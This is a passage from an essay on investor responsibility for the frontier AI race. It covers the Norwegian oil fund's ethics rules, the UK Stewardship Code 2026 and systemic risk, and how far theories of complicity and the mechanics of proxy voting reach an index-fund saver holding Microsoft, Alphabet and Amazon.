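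The Council's account partly supports her. In judging a company's part in a war, it considers how much the company's products matter to the abuse and whether they are specially adapted for the conflict. Ordinary office software would probably not meet those criteria, but a cloud contract designed for an army might. Norges Bank could also reject the Council's advice, because the guidelines allowed exclusion for misconduct but did not require it. Between 2015 and 2025 it chose observation for seven companies that the Council wanted to exclude, and engagement for ten others that the Council wanted to exclude or observe. A recommendation against Microsoft would therefore have embarrassed Norges Bank without forcing it to sell.

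Stoltenberg could reply that Norges Bank would have found it very hard to reject a well-argued public recommendation. In the debate, recorded in another issue of Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2025), the Conservative Henrik Asheim said the Council was applying the rules with a lower threshold than before. Kirsti Bergstø of the Socialist Left asked whether shielding technology companies itself politicised the fund.

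The dispute was about war and human rights, and nobody had proposed excluding the companies for racing to develop AI. But Stoltenberg's argument depends on the companies' size, so it would apply whatever they had done. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* criticises the implication that a large enough company is "effectively shielded from divestment, regardless of its conduct".

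### What the review proposed

At the government's request, a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, reviewed the whole framework and reported on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), explains the committee's main proposals. When the Council finds a risk of serious wrongdoing, Norges Bank should normally try to influence the company first and exclude it only if that fails. The Council would remain independent but would no longer recommend a particular measure, leaving that choice to Norges Bank.

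Much of the public anger was about a different proposal, to let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the committee would let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, argues that the changes could in practice largely protect Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies from exclusion.

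The new rules would not formally exempt any company. However, Norges Bank is responsible for the fund's returns, and excluding a company as large as Microsoft could noticeably change them. If the Council could no longer publicly recommend exclusion, Norges Bank would find it easier to keep talking to a company indefinitely instead of excluding it. The proposals must still go through a public consultation and then parliament.

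The fund also runs a financial risk by staying invested. According to its own stress test, a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce the fund's value by about a third. Shares make up about 70% of the fund, and the seven largest companies only about 11%, so a loss that large is possible only if the fall spreads to many other companies. The test shows that NBIM takes the danger of an AI bubble seriously, but the test does not cover a loss of control over AI.

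### What one owner's sale does

Selling a company's shares affects the company mainly by raising its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for financing it. When one investor sells, others have to hold more of the shares, and they want a slightly higher return for the extra risk. *The Impact of Impact Investing*, by the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, shows that the size of this effect depends on how much of all invested money belongs to investors who refuse to own the shares, how much of the market those shares make up, and how closely their prices move with those of other shares.

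A simplified version of the reasoning gives

extra return ≈ 2 × *m* × *t* × (1 − *r*) × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Here *m* is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, *t* is the targeted companies' fraction of the market, *r* is their correlation with other shares, and *s* is the sellers' fraction of all invested money. The formula assumes that the targeted shares and the rest are each about as volatile as the whole market.

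Suppose *m* is 5%, *t* is 10% and *r* is 0.8. The last column applies the extra return to the $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend in 2026.

| Sellers' part of invested money | Extra return demanded | Yearly cost on $220 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (about the fund's share) | 0.003 percentage points | $7 million |
| 20% | 0.05 percentage points | $110 million |
| 50% | 0.2 percentage points | $440 million |

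If the Norwegian fund sold its Amazon shares, Amazon would face an extra cost of $7 million a year, which it would hardly notice. The cost is small because Amazon's shares resemble many others, so other investors would need only a slight discount to buy more of them. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that selling has too little effect to change companies' investment decisions, and that investors who want change should keep their shares and vote.

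The model leaves out the publicity an exclusion would bring. The fund is the world's largest sovereign investor, and if it excluded Amazon over safety, other funds might do the same and engineers might hesitate to work there. The reaction to Caterpillar's exclusion shows how much attention such a decision gets. But most of the publicity comes from the accusation, which NBIM could make while keeping its shares.

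Selling also ends the owner's share of the profits. In the November debate, Bjørnar Moxnes of the left-wing Red Party distinguished buying a company's machines, which earns the company money, from owning its shares, which earns Norway money. An owner may reasonably refuse to profit from something it thinks is wrong, even if refusing changes nothing. Selling therefore answers the benefit test of blame, but it does little for the people the race endangers, and the buyer of the shares may vote with the board every time.

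### When voting does more than selling

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares the two strategies for shareholders who care at least a little about other people. Suppose delaying a model would cost Microsoft's shareholders $100 million and spare the public an expected $1 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100. If preventing each dollar of harm to strangers is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, the delay's benefit to the public is worth $100,000 to her. She should vote for the delay whenever her vote might be decisive.

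Selling requires much more of her. She gives up an investment she would otherwise keep, and somebody who doesn't care about the harm buys it at a small discount. If Microsoft's managers care only about the company's market value, they will choose the delay only if enough people sell to reduce that value by more than $100 million.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that voting achieves the best result for society if most shareholders care even slightly about others. If most are entirely selfish, selling works better than voting, though it usually falls short of the best result too.

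Their argument favours voting at Microsoft and Amazon, where outside shareholders could win. At Alphabet, the result depends on how much two people, Page and Brin, care about the harm. Selling would barely affect them either, so public criticism and private meetings are NBIM's most useful tools there. The model also assumes that a vote binds the company and that the right question is on the ballot. Neither has been true of the AI race so far, so an owner that relies on voting would have to help get that question onto the ballot.

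### Does staying invested create a duty to do more?

An owner that calls a company too important to sell has a reason to keep its shares, but that reason does not justify staying silent. The owner also keeps receiving its share of the profits, whatever the company does. The Norwegian government estimates in its *Executive summary* of a report to parliament that the fund will pay for about 27% of the government's budget in 2026. Norway therefore has a stronger financial reason than most owners to stay invested.

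Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that stays in a business relationship because it is too important to end should be able to show that it keeps trying to reduce the harm while abuse continues, and should accept the consequences of staying. According to *Responsible asset management* (2026), a report from LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, Stoltenberg has said that the fund's new framework will build on these principles. The principles concern human rights abuses, and a risk from future AI may not count as one. But their reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of harm, so Norway should also apply it to the AI race.

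Microsoft's board now knows that the fund is very unlikely to sell its shares, so it may take NBIM's questions less seriously. But Norway's own parliament weakened the fund's position, so that weakness is a poor excuse for the Norwegian state not to do more as an owner. A sale would also have cost the companies very little, so the fund mainly lost the force of a public accusation.

NBIM could recover much of that force by being more open. Under the interim rules, the Council's risk assessments stay secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has warned Norges Bank about Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon. NBIM could publish the questions it puts to the three boards about competition and safety testing, say which answers it found inadequate, and vote against the directors responsible. It already announces its votes, so this would take little extra work.

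NBIM deserves credit for opposing the boards of Alphabet and Microsoft when supporting them would have been easier, but those votes were about human rights, pay and who chairs the board. If it has not pressed the companies about the AI race in private, it bears some blame, because it had written about AI's severe risks by August 2023 and faced none of the legal limits that now restrict Vanguard. The government and the lawmakers who voted for the suspension are mainly to blame for making the largest companies so hard to exclude.

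## The UK Stewardship Code: what signatories owe on systemic risk

The UK Stewardship Code is a voluntary set of principles for looking after other people's investments, and 290 organisations have signed it. Asset owners and managers that sign undertake to identify and respond to systemic risks. If they own shares in Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon, that undertaking could cover the frontier AI race, but they could probably satisfy the Code without doing anything about it.

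### Who signs, and what happens to those that fall short

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets the UK's accounting and corporate governance standards, published the first version of the Code in July 2010. PRI describes it as a response to the 2008 financial crisis and to the Walker Review, which had recommended that shareholders engage more to help prevent governance failures. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026.

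Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds can sign the Code, as can managers that serve UK clients or invest in UK assets, according to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet* (2026). Firms that advise investors on stewardship can also sign. The FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026) lists 197 asset managers, 74 asset owners and 19 service providers. The final list under the 2020 Code was almost identical, and its signatories represented £57.3 trillion of assets, according to LexisNexis' *FRC announces final UK Stewardship Code 2020 signatories ahead of 2026 transition*.

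Signatories send the FRC a report each year on what they did and the results. They also describe their policies and staff at least once every four years. The Code works on an "apply and explain" basis, so signatories choose how to apply each relevant principle but must explain what they did. The FRC assesses the quality of the report, not whether a manager voted the right way at Amazon.

The penalty for a poor report is losing a place on the FRC's public list. In 2021 the FRC accepted 125 of 189 applicants, including BlackRock, according to IR Impact's *FRC publishes signatories to new UK Stewardship Code* (2021). Sustainable Investor's *Four-fifths of UK Asset Owners Meet New Stewardship Criteria* reports that the FRC refused to name the applicants it rejected. The FRC later removed NatWest's pension scheme and the manager J O Hambro, and restored the proxy adviser ISS in the same round,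 according to Responsible Investor's *UK reporting regulator delists two stewardship code signatories*.

A firm that loses its place on the signatory list can lose clients, because some look for signatories when they choose a manager. But firms can also choose to leave. When the FRC told 40 asset managers to improve their reports or come off the list, about half improved and the rest quit, IPE reports. ShareAction, which campaigns for responsible investment, wants a tougher and more open process. ShareAction representative Lewis Johnston calls some signatories' stewardship "questionable at best" in The Independent's *Hold firms signed up to sustainability code to higher standards, watchdog urged*.

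The FRC has suspended even this penalty for existing signatories in 2026. They remain signatories as long as they submit a report, and assessment resumes in 2027, according to the FRC's *How to report on the UK Stewardship Code 2026*. New applicants must still pass an assessment.

### How the 2026 Code differs from the 2020 Code

The table compares the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2020* (2020) and *UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) on the points that matter most for AI. Systemic risk moved from Principle 4 in the 2020 Code to Principle 2 in the 2026 Code.

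| Subject | 2020 Code | 2026 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of stewardship | Long-term value for clients, "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society" | "Long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries" |
| Meaning of systemic risk | A risk that may cause an industry, market or economy to collapse | A risk that investors cannot reduce by diversifying |
| Examples of systemic risk | Climate change; the failure of one or more businesses | None |
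| Investments | Explain how the signatory adjusted them in response to these risks | Describe how these risks relate to them |
| Contact with companies about systemic risk | Explain work with "stakeholders", who may include companies | Explain engagement with companies, "as applicable" |
| Stronger pressure on companies | A separate principle | Explain it "where you have done so" |
| Results | Assess how effectively the signatory identified and responded to these risks | Report any progress after applying stronger pressure |
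| Reasons for votes | Explain some or all, particularly votes against boards or shareholder proposals | Explain some |

The new version is weaker in most, but not all, of these respects. The 2020 principle on systemic risk mentioned companies only as one of many groups an investor might work with. Under the 2026 principle, signatories are asked specifically about their engagement with companies, which should make it easier for a client to see whether a manager raised AI with Microsoft's board.

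The loss of the self-assessment matters more. Under the 2020 Code, a manager had to judge whether its work on systemic risk had achieved anything. Under the new Code, it can describe a few meetings and a consultation response without making that judgment, though it is still expected to report outcomes in general and give an honest account of setbacks.

### Why the FRC changed the Code

The FRC revised its definition of stewardship because some investors had taken the old one to mean that every signatory must show it had benefited the economy, the environment and society (*Feedback statement*, 2025). The FRC thinks each signatory should decide its own investment objectives. It first proposed saying that good stewardship "may lead to wider benefits", but changed this after a consultation. In the Code's introduction, it now expects investors to consider the economy, the environment and society,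 because their beneficiaries' interests depend on all three. The wording comes partly from the Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to consider the community and the environment while promoting their company's success.

The FRC also wanted shorter reports and fewer box-ticking answers. It merged the principles on engagement, collaboration and escalation (putting more pressure on a company that doesn't respond) because it regards collaboration and escalation as tools rather than ends in themselves. About two thirds of the 182 written responses to the consultation came from asset managers, asset owners and service providers, the groups that write the reports.

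Politics probably contributed. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that the government made economic growth and competitiveness an explicit part of the FRC's remit in 2023. It adds that the 2020 Code had not noticeably increased shareholder engagement, so the FRC had less reason to defend the old requirements.

In its first review of signatories' reports, the FRC (2026) found that about 70% were shorter than the year before, and that the average cut was 20%. Shorter reports save staff time, but they don't show whether signatories spent that time on stewardship.

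### What the critics say

Pensions for Purpose, which promotes investment with social benefits, called the new definition a "retreat from the public purpose of stewardship" (Pensions Age, *Updated UK Stewardship Code definition prompts concerns*). PIRC, which advises pension funds, called it a "step in the wrong direction" (Simmons & Simmons, *FRC publishes revised UK Stewardship Code 2026*). ShareAction expects the effects to reach other countries (Sustainable Investor).

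*Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose*, by Rafael Savva, a legal scholar at Lancaster University, is more sympathetic to the FRC. It argues that the new definition usefully confirms what the law already implied: investors serve their clients first, and wider benefits are a possible by-product. But investors might now deal with social harms only when doing so improves returns. The definition could also make it harder for an investor to defend giving up some return for a wider goal, even if its clients want that.

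The new definition probably changes little for the worst dangers of AI, because a catastrophe would destroy clients' savings too. The critics' objection is stronger for harms that don't reduce returns. If Amazon replaced warehouse workers with machines and became more profitable, a signatory would find it harder to justify raising the workers' losses with the company now than under the 2020 definition.

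### Does the AI race count as a systemic risk?

Neither version's principle on systemic risk mentions AI, but a loss of control over advanced AI would fit both definitions. It could make an economy collapse, and an investor could not avoid the risk by owning more companies. The frontier AI race also fits if it makes such a disaster more likely.

Signatories decide which systemic risks are "key", and the 2026 Code invites them to report opportunities as well as risks. So one manager could list AI as a source of growth and another as a possible stock market bubble, without either addressing what happens if competition leads developers to shorten safety tests.

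PRI has asked the FRC to strengthen its guidance on this principle by encouraging signatories to consider their exposure to system-level risks and by presenting public policy work as a way to reduce them. Policy work would suit the AI race, because asking governments for a common rule on safety audits carries much less antitrust risk than asking competitors to slow down. But the FRC's guidance is optional, so signatories could ignore the changes.

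### Vanguard and Railpen

Vanguard's UK arm is a signatory, and the FRC's *Preparing for the UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) reproduces part of its report as a good example of how to explain an investment approach. The FRC chose the passage for its clarity, not for anything Vanguard had done about systemic risk.

Vanguard supported none of the 15 AI proposals that Stewart and Meng examined at US companies, yet its UK arm still met the FRC's standard. The Code doesn't require signatories to vote a particular way, so a client can't treat signatory status as evidence that a manager supports even modest requests for information about AI.

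The promises Vanguard made to settle the Texas coal case don't cover its funds based outside the United States, so Vanguard has more freedom to press Microsoft on those funds' behalf. That freedom may be hard to use in a meeting, because Vanguard describes a single stewardship programme for the index funds it advises, and the same staff would probably be speaking for its American funds too. Voting is simpler, because Vanguard could vote its British funds' shares differently from its American funds' shares.

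Railpen, the railway workers' pension manager, was on the first list of signatories to the 2020 Code. It has published a framework for judging how companies manage AI risks. A signatory could report this kind of work under Principle 2, because other investors can adopt the framework as a common standard. The framework would be relevant to the frontier AI race if Railpen used it to ask Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon whether competition affects their safety tests. Asking only how banks or retailers use AI would be useful, but it would not address the race.

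### How to comply while doing nothing about the race

The table shows how the FRC would probably treat five reports from an investor that holds shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, assuming the investor met the other principles.

| What the investor reports on systemic risk | Complies with Principle 2? | Acts on the AI race? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Work on climate change and interest rates, with no mention of AI | Yes | No |
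| The same work, with AI listed as an opportunity and a possible bubble | Yes | No |
| The AI race named as a key risk, but no response to it | Doubtful | No |
| Questions to all three boards about safety tests, and support for compulsory audits | Yes | Yes |

The fourth investor has been more candid about AI than the second, but the second complies more safely. Once an investor names the race as a key risk, readers will expect it to respond, so an investor that wants an easy assessment has a reason not to mention the race. The FRC could remove this incentive by asking signatories to name the serious risks they considered but decided not to work on, and to explain why.

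Investors have taken the more demanding route on other subjects. Sustainable Investor describes a shareholder proposal by the Australian pension fund HESTA and the French manager Amundi that asked Tyson Foods, an American meat company, to follow World Health Organization guidance on antibiotics for farm animals. Heavy use may raise a meat producer's profits, but it breeds infections that drugs can't treat, and the whole economy pays for those. The guidance gave the investors an outside standard to cite, as independent safety audits could for a signatory engaging with Alphabet.

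### Other codes

Japan's Stewardship Code, issued by its Financial Services Agency, focuses more on individual companies and aims to improve their long-term value and growth through dialogue with investors. Signatories may depart from a principle if they explain why. Unlike the FRC, the agency lists signatories without grading their reports. Signatories could more easily use this code to question Microsoft about AI's risks to the company than about the risks its AI poses to others.

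The International Corporate Governance Network, an association of investors, publishes stewardship principles that serve as a model for national codes. The principles encourage investors to pay attention to long-term systemic threats, but no regulator checks whether they do.

PRI's six principles commit investors to consider environmental, social and governance issues and to be active owners, where consistent with their duties to clients. Signatories must report, and PRI can remove those that miss its minimum requirements. The principles are broad enough to cover the AI race but don't require anyone to address it.

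### Does a promise make inaction worse?

Suppose two asset managers each own 3% of Amazon and know the same facts about AI, but only one has signed the Code. Neither ever asks Amazon's board about the race. Their silence is equally bad for the people the race endangers. But a pension trustee may have hired the signatory because it was on the FRC's list, and if so, that trustee has been misled. The signatory has also earned fees partly by promising work it didn't do.

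Shareholders can reasonably dispute whether they have a duty to act, but signatories to the Code have partly conceded the point by undertaking to respond to systemic risks. A signatory may still argue that the AI race isn't one of those risks, but it should be able to explain why.

The promise is too vague to add much blame. Signatories don't promise to slow AI development. A manager kept its promise if it studied the race, concluded that the danger was small and told its clients so, even if that conclusion was wrong. But a large manager that still hadn't considered the question by 2025 broke its promise, given how many public warnings it had received. The promise was also more demanding then, because the 2020 Code still applied and required signatories to assess their own effectiveness.

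Blaming signatories more may give cautious firms a reason not to sign, but a firm that doesn't sign escapes only the charge of breaking a promise. It is still responsible for how it votes and for what it fails to ask. A manager that holds 8% of Microsoft and has promised nothing may well deserve more blame than a signatory that holds 0.1%, because it could have achieved far more.

An empty promise could also harm the public if it persuaded a government that investors were already dealing with the danger. There is no sign that this has happened with AI. Such a promise is more likely to reassure clients, and as Savva points out, the Code depends on clients to notice and punish poor stewardship.

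Pension funds that sign the Code "cannot delegate their responsibility". A fund that leaves all its voting and company meetings to BlackRock doesn't have to report on those activities itself, but it must explain how it chose BlackRock and how it supervises the firm's stewardship. In its review, the FRC named the oversight of outside managers as an area for signatories to strengthen. A fund therefore can't answer a question about the AI race by saying that its manager handles such things. It should at least ask what the manager has said to the boards of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and tell its members the answer.

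## A saver with an index fund: how far responsibility reaches

Pension funds and asset managers invest other people's money, so those people might share some of the blame. Take a saver with $100,000 in the Vanguard 500 Index Fund, which tracks the S&P 500. She owns a little of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and has never voted at any of them. The main philosophical theories of complicity give little reason to blame her for the AI race. But they suggest that she should take some small steps against it, several of which require almost nothing of her.

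### What $100,000 buys

An S&P 500 fund puts the most money into the companies with the highest market value. US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) gives the weights and share prices for 7 May 2026. The last column shows her shares' votes as a proportion of all shareholder votes in each company.

| Holding | Weight | Her money | Her shares | Her fraction of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
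| Microsoft | 4.59% | $4,590 | 11.1 | 1 in 670 million |
| Amazon | 4.36% | $4,360 | 16.0 | 1 in 670 million |
| Alphabet Class A | 3.73% | $3,730 | 9.3 | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| Alphabet Class C | 3.46% | $3,460 | 8.7 | None |
| Total | 16.14% | $16,140 | | |

About $16 of every $100 she has saved is in the three companies. The proportion changes with share prices, but State Street's S&P 500 fund still had 15.6% in them on 15 June, according to Pensions & Investments. She has more money in Alphabet than in Microsoft or Amazon, but her share of the votes at Alphabet is less than half her share at either of the other two.

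The saver doesn't cast even these votes, because the fund owns the shares. Unless she chooses otherwise, Vanguard's staff vote them under a policy that the fund's trustees have adopted. In 2025 Vanguard evaluated 241 environmental and social proposals at US companies and supported none, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard releases investment stewardship report* (2026). If she left the voting to Vanguard, she therefore gave those proposals no more support than if she had told it to support none of them.

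### Taking part in a collective act

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a harm that would have happened without them. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed home. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that no airman was accountable. In his view, each airman intended to do his part in the raid, and this intention connects him to the whole result.

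If Kutz is right, the saver cannot defend herself by pointing out how little she owns. Her responsibility depends on whether she means to do her part in a joint effort. An engineer who builds Amazon's data centres for Anthropic means to do his part, even if he only wants the salary, because Kutz doesn't require participants to like the goal. An investor who bought Amazon shares because she wanted the company to win the AI race comes fairly close. The index saver is further from it, because she wanted a pension and bought whatever the index contained.

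Even if owning shares is a joint project, in which many people pool their money to make a profit, it makes her a participant only in profit-making, and most of her money went to previous shareholders, not to the companies. The race also differs from the bombing raid because the airmen were carrying out one plan, while the AI developers are trying to beat each other, and several of their leaders say they would rather slow down. Kutz's argument applies better to an asset manager's stewardship staff, who knowingly play a part in how these companies are run.

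### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin ask how complicit a person is, and not just whether she is. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) they discuss aid workers in the refugee camps that filled after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The food and medicine kept refugees alive, but they also sustained the killers who controlled the camps. Lepora and Goodin's way of grading such cases comes to roughly this:

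blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person's responsibility depends on how freely she acted and on what she knew or should have known. Badness is how bad the main wrong is, contribution is how much her act helped it along, and shared purpose is how much she wanted what the wrongdoers wanted.

The saver doesn't want developers to cut corners on safety, so the second term of the sum is zero. Her contribution in the first term is tiny, but a catastrophe could be so bad that the product of the two isn't obviously negligible. We can't tell from the formula without estimates of both her contribution and the severity of a catastrophe.

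Lepora and Goodin also count an act as a contribution only if it could have been essential to the wrong. A vote could conceivably be decisive at Microsoft, but not at Alphabet while Page and Brin vote together. By this standard, her Alphabet shares hardly make her complicit.

The same formula gives a much higher figure for Vanguard, because its staff know more than the saver does, choose how to vote, and control nearly a tenth of the votes at Microsoft.

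### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that everyone who helps to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. Most of them are not guilty of anything, and she thought that looking for culprits was often a mistake. Her main example is the sweatshop. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners may all follow the accepted rules and still, together, keep garment workers in terrible conditions. People who share this responsibility can meet it only by acting with others. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they gain, how strong an interest they have in change, and whether they belong to a group that can act together.

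The saver has almost no power. She gains a little from the companies' profits and has as much interest as anyone in avoiding a catastrophe. She may belong to a union or a pension plan that could speak for thousands of people. Young's account describes her position better than Kutz's, because the AI race looks more like a trap created by ordinary incentives than a shared plan.

In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that Young can't separate responsibility from blame for long. If someone had a responsibility to act and didn't, she is to blame once the time to act has passed. The objection seems right, but she is to blame only in proportion to what she failed to do. A saver who could have written to her pension trustee but didn't is to blame for not writing, which is much less serious than being to blame for the race.

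### Profiting from a wrong

Suppose someone gives you a bicycle that turns out to be stolen. You did nothing wrong by accepting it, but you should give it back. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Butt argues more broadly that people who gain from an injustice can owe something to its victims even if they neither caused the injustice nor asked for the gain.

The saver's gain is probably modest. If racing has raised the hyperscalers' value by 5%, the figure invented earlier for the universal owner, about $770 of her $16,140 comes from racing.

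It is less clear that she owes this money to anyone. Butt's argument applies only if there is a wrong and a victim. Exposing billions of people to a serious risk without their agreement may well be a wrong, but if no catastrophe has happened, nobody has lost anything that she could return. She is also one of the people at risk. The most sensible way to apply the argument would be to spend the $770 on reducing the danger, for example by funding independent research on AI safety. Even then, she would be paying a debt rather than a penalty for doing wrong.

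### Clean hands

She could also try to stop owning the companies. Ethical funds traditionally avoid certain shares, as if owning them morally tainted the owner. In *The Ethics of Investing* (2008), the philosopher Joakim Sandberg finds the arguments for this weak if avoiding the shares changes nothing for the people the companies harm. He thinks investors should look for strategies that do some good.

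Selling her $16,140 of shares would affect the companies even less than a sale by Norway's fund, which would barely affect them. So the case for selling depends almost entirely on whether avoiding complicity matters in itself. It may matter to her, but selling can also make her feel finished with the problem.

In any case, it is hard to avoid these companies with an index fund. ProShares runs a fund that holds the S&P 500 without its technology companies. Index providers class Amazon as a retailer and Alphabet as a communications company, so the fund leaves out only Microsoft of the three and puts more of its money into the other two. On 22 January 2026, it had 5.80% in Amazon and 4.89% in Alphabet's Class A shares, according to ProShares. If the saver switched to it, she would have $5,800 in Amazon instead of $4,360.

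### Does one small holding make a difference?

The simplest defence of the saver is that nothing would be different if she had never invested. Kutz thinks this is irrelevant. Other philosophers answer that she might make a difference, because a tiny chance of a very large effect can be worth taking seriously.

Shelly Kagan gives the standard example in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). A butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises, but one in every 25 triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know where she stands in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more chickens, so on average her purchase adds one chicken.

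The same reasoning can make a vote look valuable. Suppose Microsoft's shareholders cast 5 billion votes on a proposal for independent safety audits, and support is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. That range covers 1 billion possible totals. Switching the saver's 11 votes from against to for changes the result only if the proposal would otherwise fall short by 11 votes or fewer. The chance of that is 11 in 1 billion, or about 1 in 91 million.

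Now suppose that passing the proposal would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. Her part is

8,000 × 11 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.000088 lives

If we value a life at $10 million, her 11 votes are worth $880 to the rest of the world. That easily justifies the few minutes it takes to give Vanguard an instruction.

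### Why the argument fails when no vote is close

The weak point is the assumption that the result will be between 40% and 60%. Shareholder proposals received 27.9% support on average in 2026, which was the highest in recent years (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). The proposal on AI training data won 13% at Microsoft in 2025.

If the saver expects about 13% support and thinks her forecast is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, the chance that her votes decide the result is about 1 in 44 quintillion (44 followed by 18 zeros) under a bell curve, which makes them worth about two billionths of a dollar. Bell curves are bad at predicting surprises, so she might instead allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the result will land between 40% and 60%. On that assumption, her votes are worth 88 cents. At Alphabet they are worth nothing in this sense,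 because the founders can outvote all the other shareholders.

Mark Budolfson's *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) raises a similar objection to Kagan's example. Real supply chains have waste and spare stock, so a shopper may have good reason to think her purchase is nowhere near a trigger. Estimating its effect from the average then gives the wrong answer. A shareholder is in the same position when she can see from past results that the vote won't be close.

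A proposal can also have an effect with less than 50% of the vote. Some repeat proposals need only 25% to return to the ballot, and directors pay attention to how much support a losing proposal gets. But Microsoft's human rights proposal won 26.34% in 2025, which cleared 25% by about 70 million votes, and no director will notice 11 more.

So the defence mostly works for one saver acting alone at the companies' recent meetings, but not for savers as a group. If Vanguard's voting-choice programme covers $4 trillion and the funds in it hold Microsoft in about the same proportion as the S&P 500, the savers in those funds own roughly 440 million Microsoft shares, or almost 9% of the votes usually cast at Microsoft's meetings. If Vanguard voted those shares against the data proposal in 2024, the savers could have raised support for it from 36% to about 45%.

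### Letting someone else decide

The saver has left the voting to Vanguard. People who hire an agent usually remain responsible for whom they chose and what they told the agent to do. A landlord who hires a violent rent collector can't excuse himself by saying that he never hit anyone. But the landlord could have picked another collector, and he gives the orders. Vanguard's savers couldn't give any voting instructions until 2023, and many workers can choose only from the few funds their employer offers.

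Some fund managers now treat a client's silence as an instruction. BlackRock describes relying on its stewardship team as "itself a choice and a deliberate decision". That is fair for a pension fund that has read the alternatives and rejected them, but a saver who has never heard of them can hardly have decided anything deliberately. The manager remains responsible for the votes it casts by default, especially as it designed the default.

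The default may soon change. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the SEC told investment advisers they need not vote every share. An adviser may agree with its client to abstain, to vote in the same proportions as other shareholders, or to let the fund's investors decide, as long as it discloses the arrangement and the client gives informed consent. An index fund adviser's client is normally the fund itself, so the fund's trustees, not the savers, would give this consent.

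Index managers would affect the results of shareholder votes if they stopped voting. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street held about a fifth of Microsoft in late 2024, when the data proposal received 36% of votes. Assuming they cast all those shares against it, support would have been around 52% if they had abstained. Abstaining would also have given more weight to any active investors who wanted Microsoft to build faster. At Alphabet, it would leave the founders with an even larger majority of the votes cast.

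### What limited liability does

The law protects shareholders from a company's debts. Suppose an AI accident left Amazon owing the victims $1 trillion more than it could pay. The saver could lose only her $4,360 of Amazon shares, and the victims would go without the $1 trillion.

This rule is useful because it lets workers spread their savings safely. If every shareholder could lose her house over any company's mistake, nobody would dare to own shares in 500 companies. But the rule was meant only to settle who pays, not who did wrong. A director who knowingly approved a reckless release would be just as much to blame if the law also protected his house.

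In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed changing the law so that when a company can't pay for the harm it has done, each shareholder pays part of the shortfall in proportion to her holding. The saver owns about one part in 670 million of Amazon, so she would owe about $1,500 of the missing $1 trillion. She could pay that without hardship, but collecting it from millions of people would be slow and expensive.

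Under the present rule, savers keep their part of the gains from racing while strangers bear most of the loss from a disaster. The saver didn't write the rule and isn't to blame for it, but fairness gives her a reason to support measures that protect those strangers, such as compulsory safety audits or a requirement that AI developers carry insurance.

### Choosing how the fund votes

The easiest thing she can do is choose a voting policy. The Vanguard 500 Index Fund is part of Vanguard's voting-choice programme, and anyone who holds it in a Vanguard account can pick a policy there for free. Savers who hold it through another broker can usually do so on the ProxyVote website. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* describes the five options, and Vanguard (2026) reports how much of the participating money has gone to each. The last column is an estimate based on those descriptions.

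| Policy | How it votes | Part of participating money, 2026 | Would it back a request for an AI safety report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | As the company's board recommends | 38% | Only if the board did |
| Fund Proxy Policy | As Vanguard's staff decide (the default) | 28% | Unlikely |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | For shareholder value; against social proposals unless they directly add revenue | 22% | Very unlikely |
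| Glass Lewis ESG | For more disclosure on environmental and social risks | 12% | Probably |
| Mirror Voting | In proportion to other shareholders | 1% | No effect on the result |

Participation rose from 82,000 investors with $9 billion in 2025 to 507,000 with $151 billion in 2026. Nearly 22 million people are eligible, so only about 2% take part, and they hold under 4% of the eligible money. Almazora reports that 85% of investors in a mid-2026 survey for Vanguard called it important for managers to consider their preferences. Many of them probably don't know they can express those preferences, or haven't yet done so.

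More participation would not necessarily promote caution. Only 12% of the participating money, about $18 billion, is voted under the one policy that would probably support more disclosure about AI. That policy was chosen by 38% of savers under 30 and 16% of those aged 62 to 80, but older people have more money. None of the five policies lets a saver vote against a director because of the AI race, and she can't decide individual ballot items herself.

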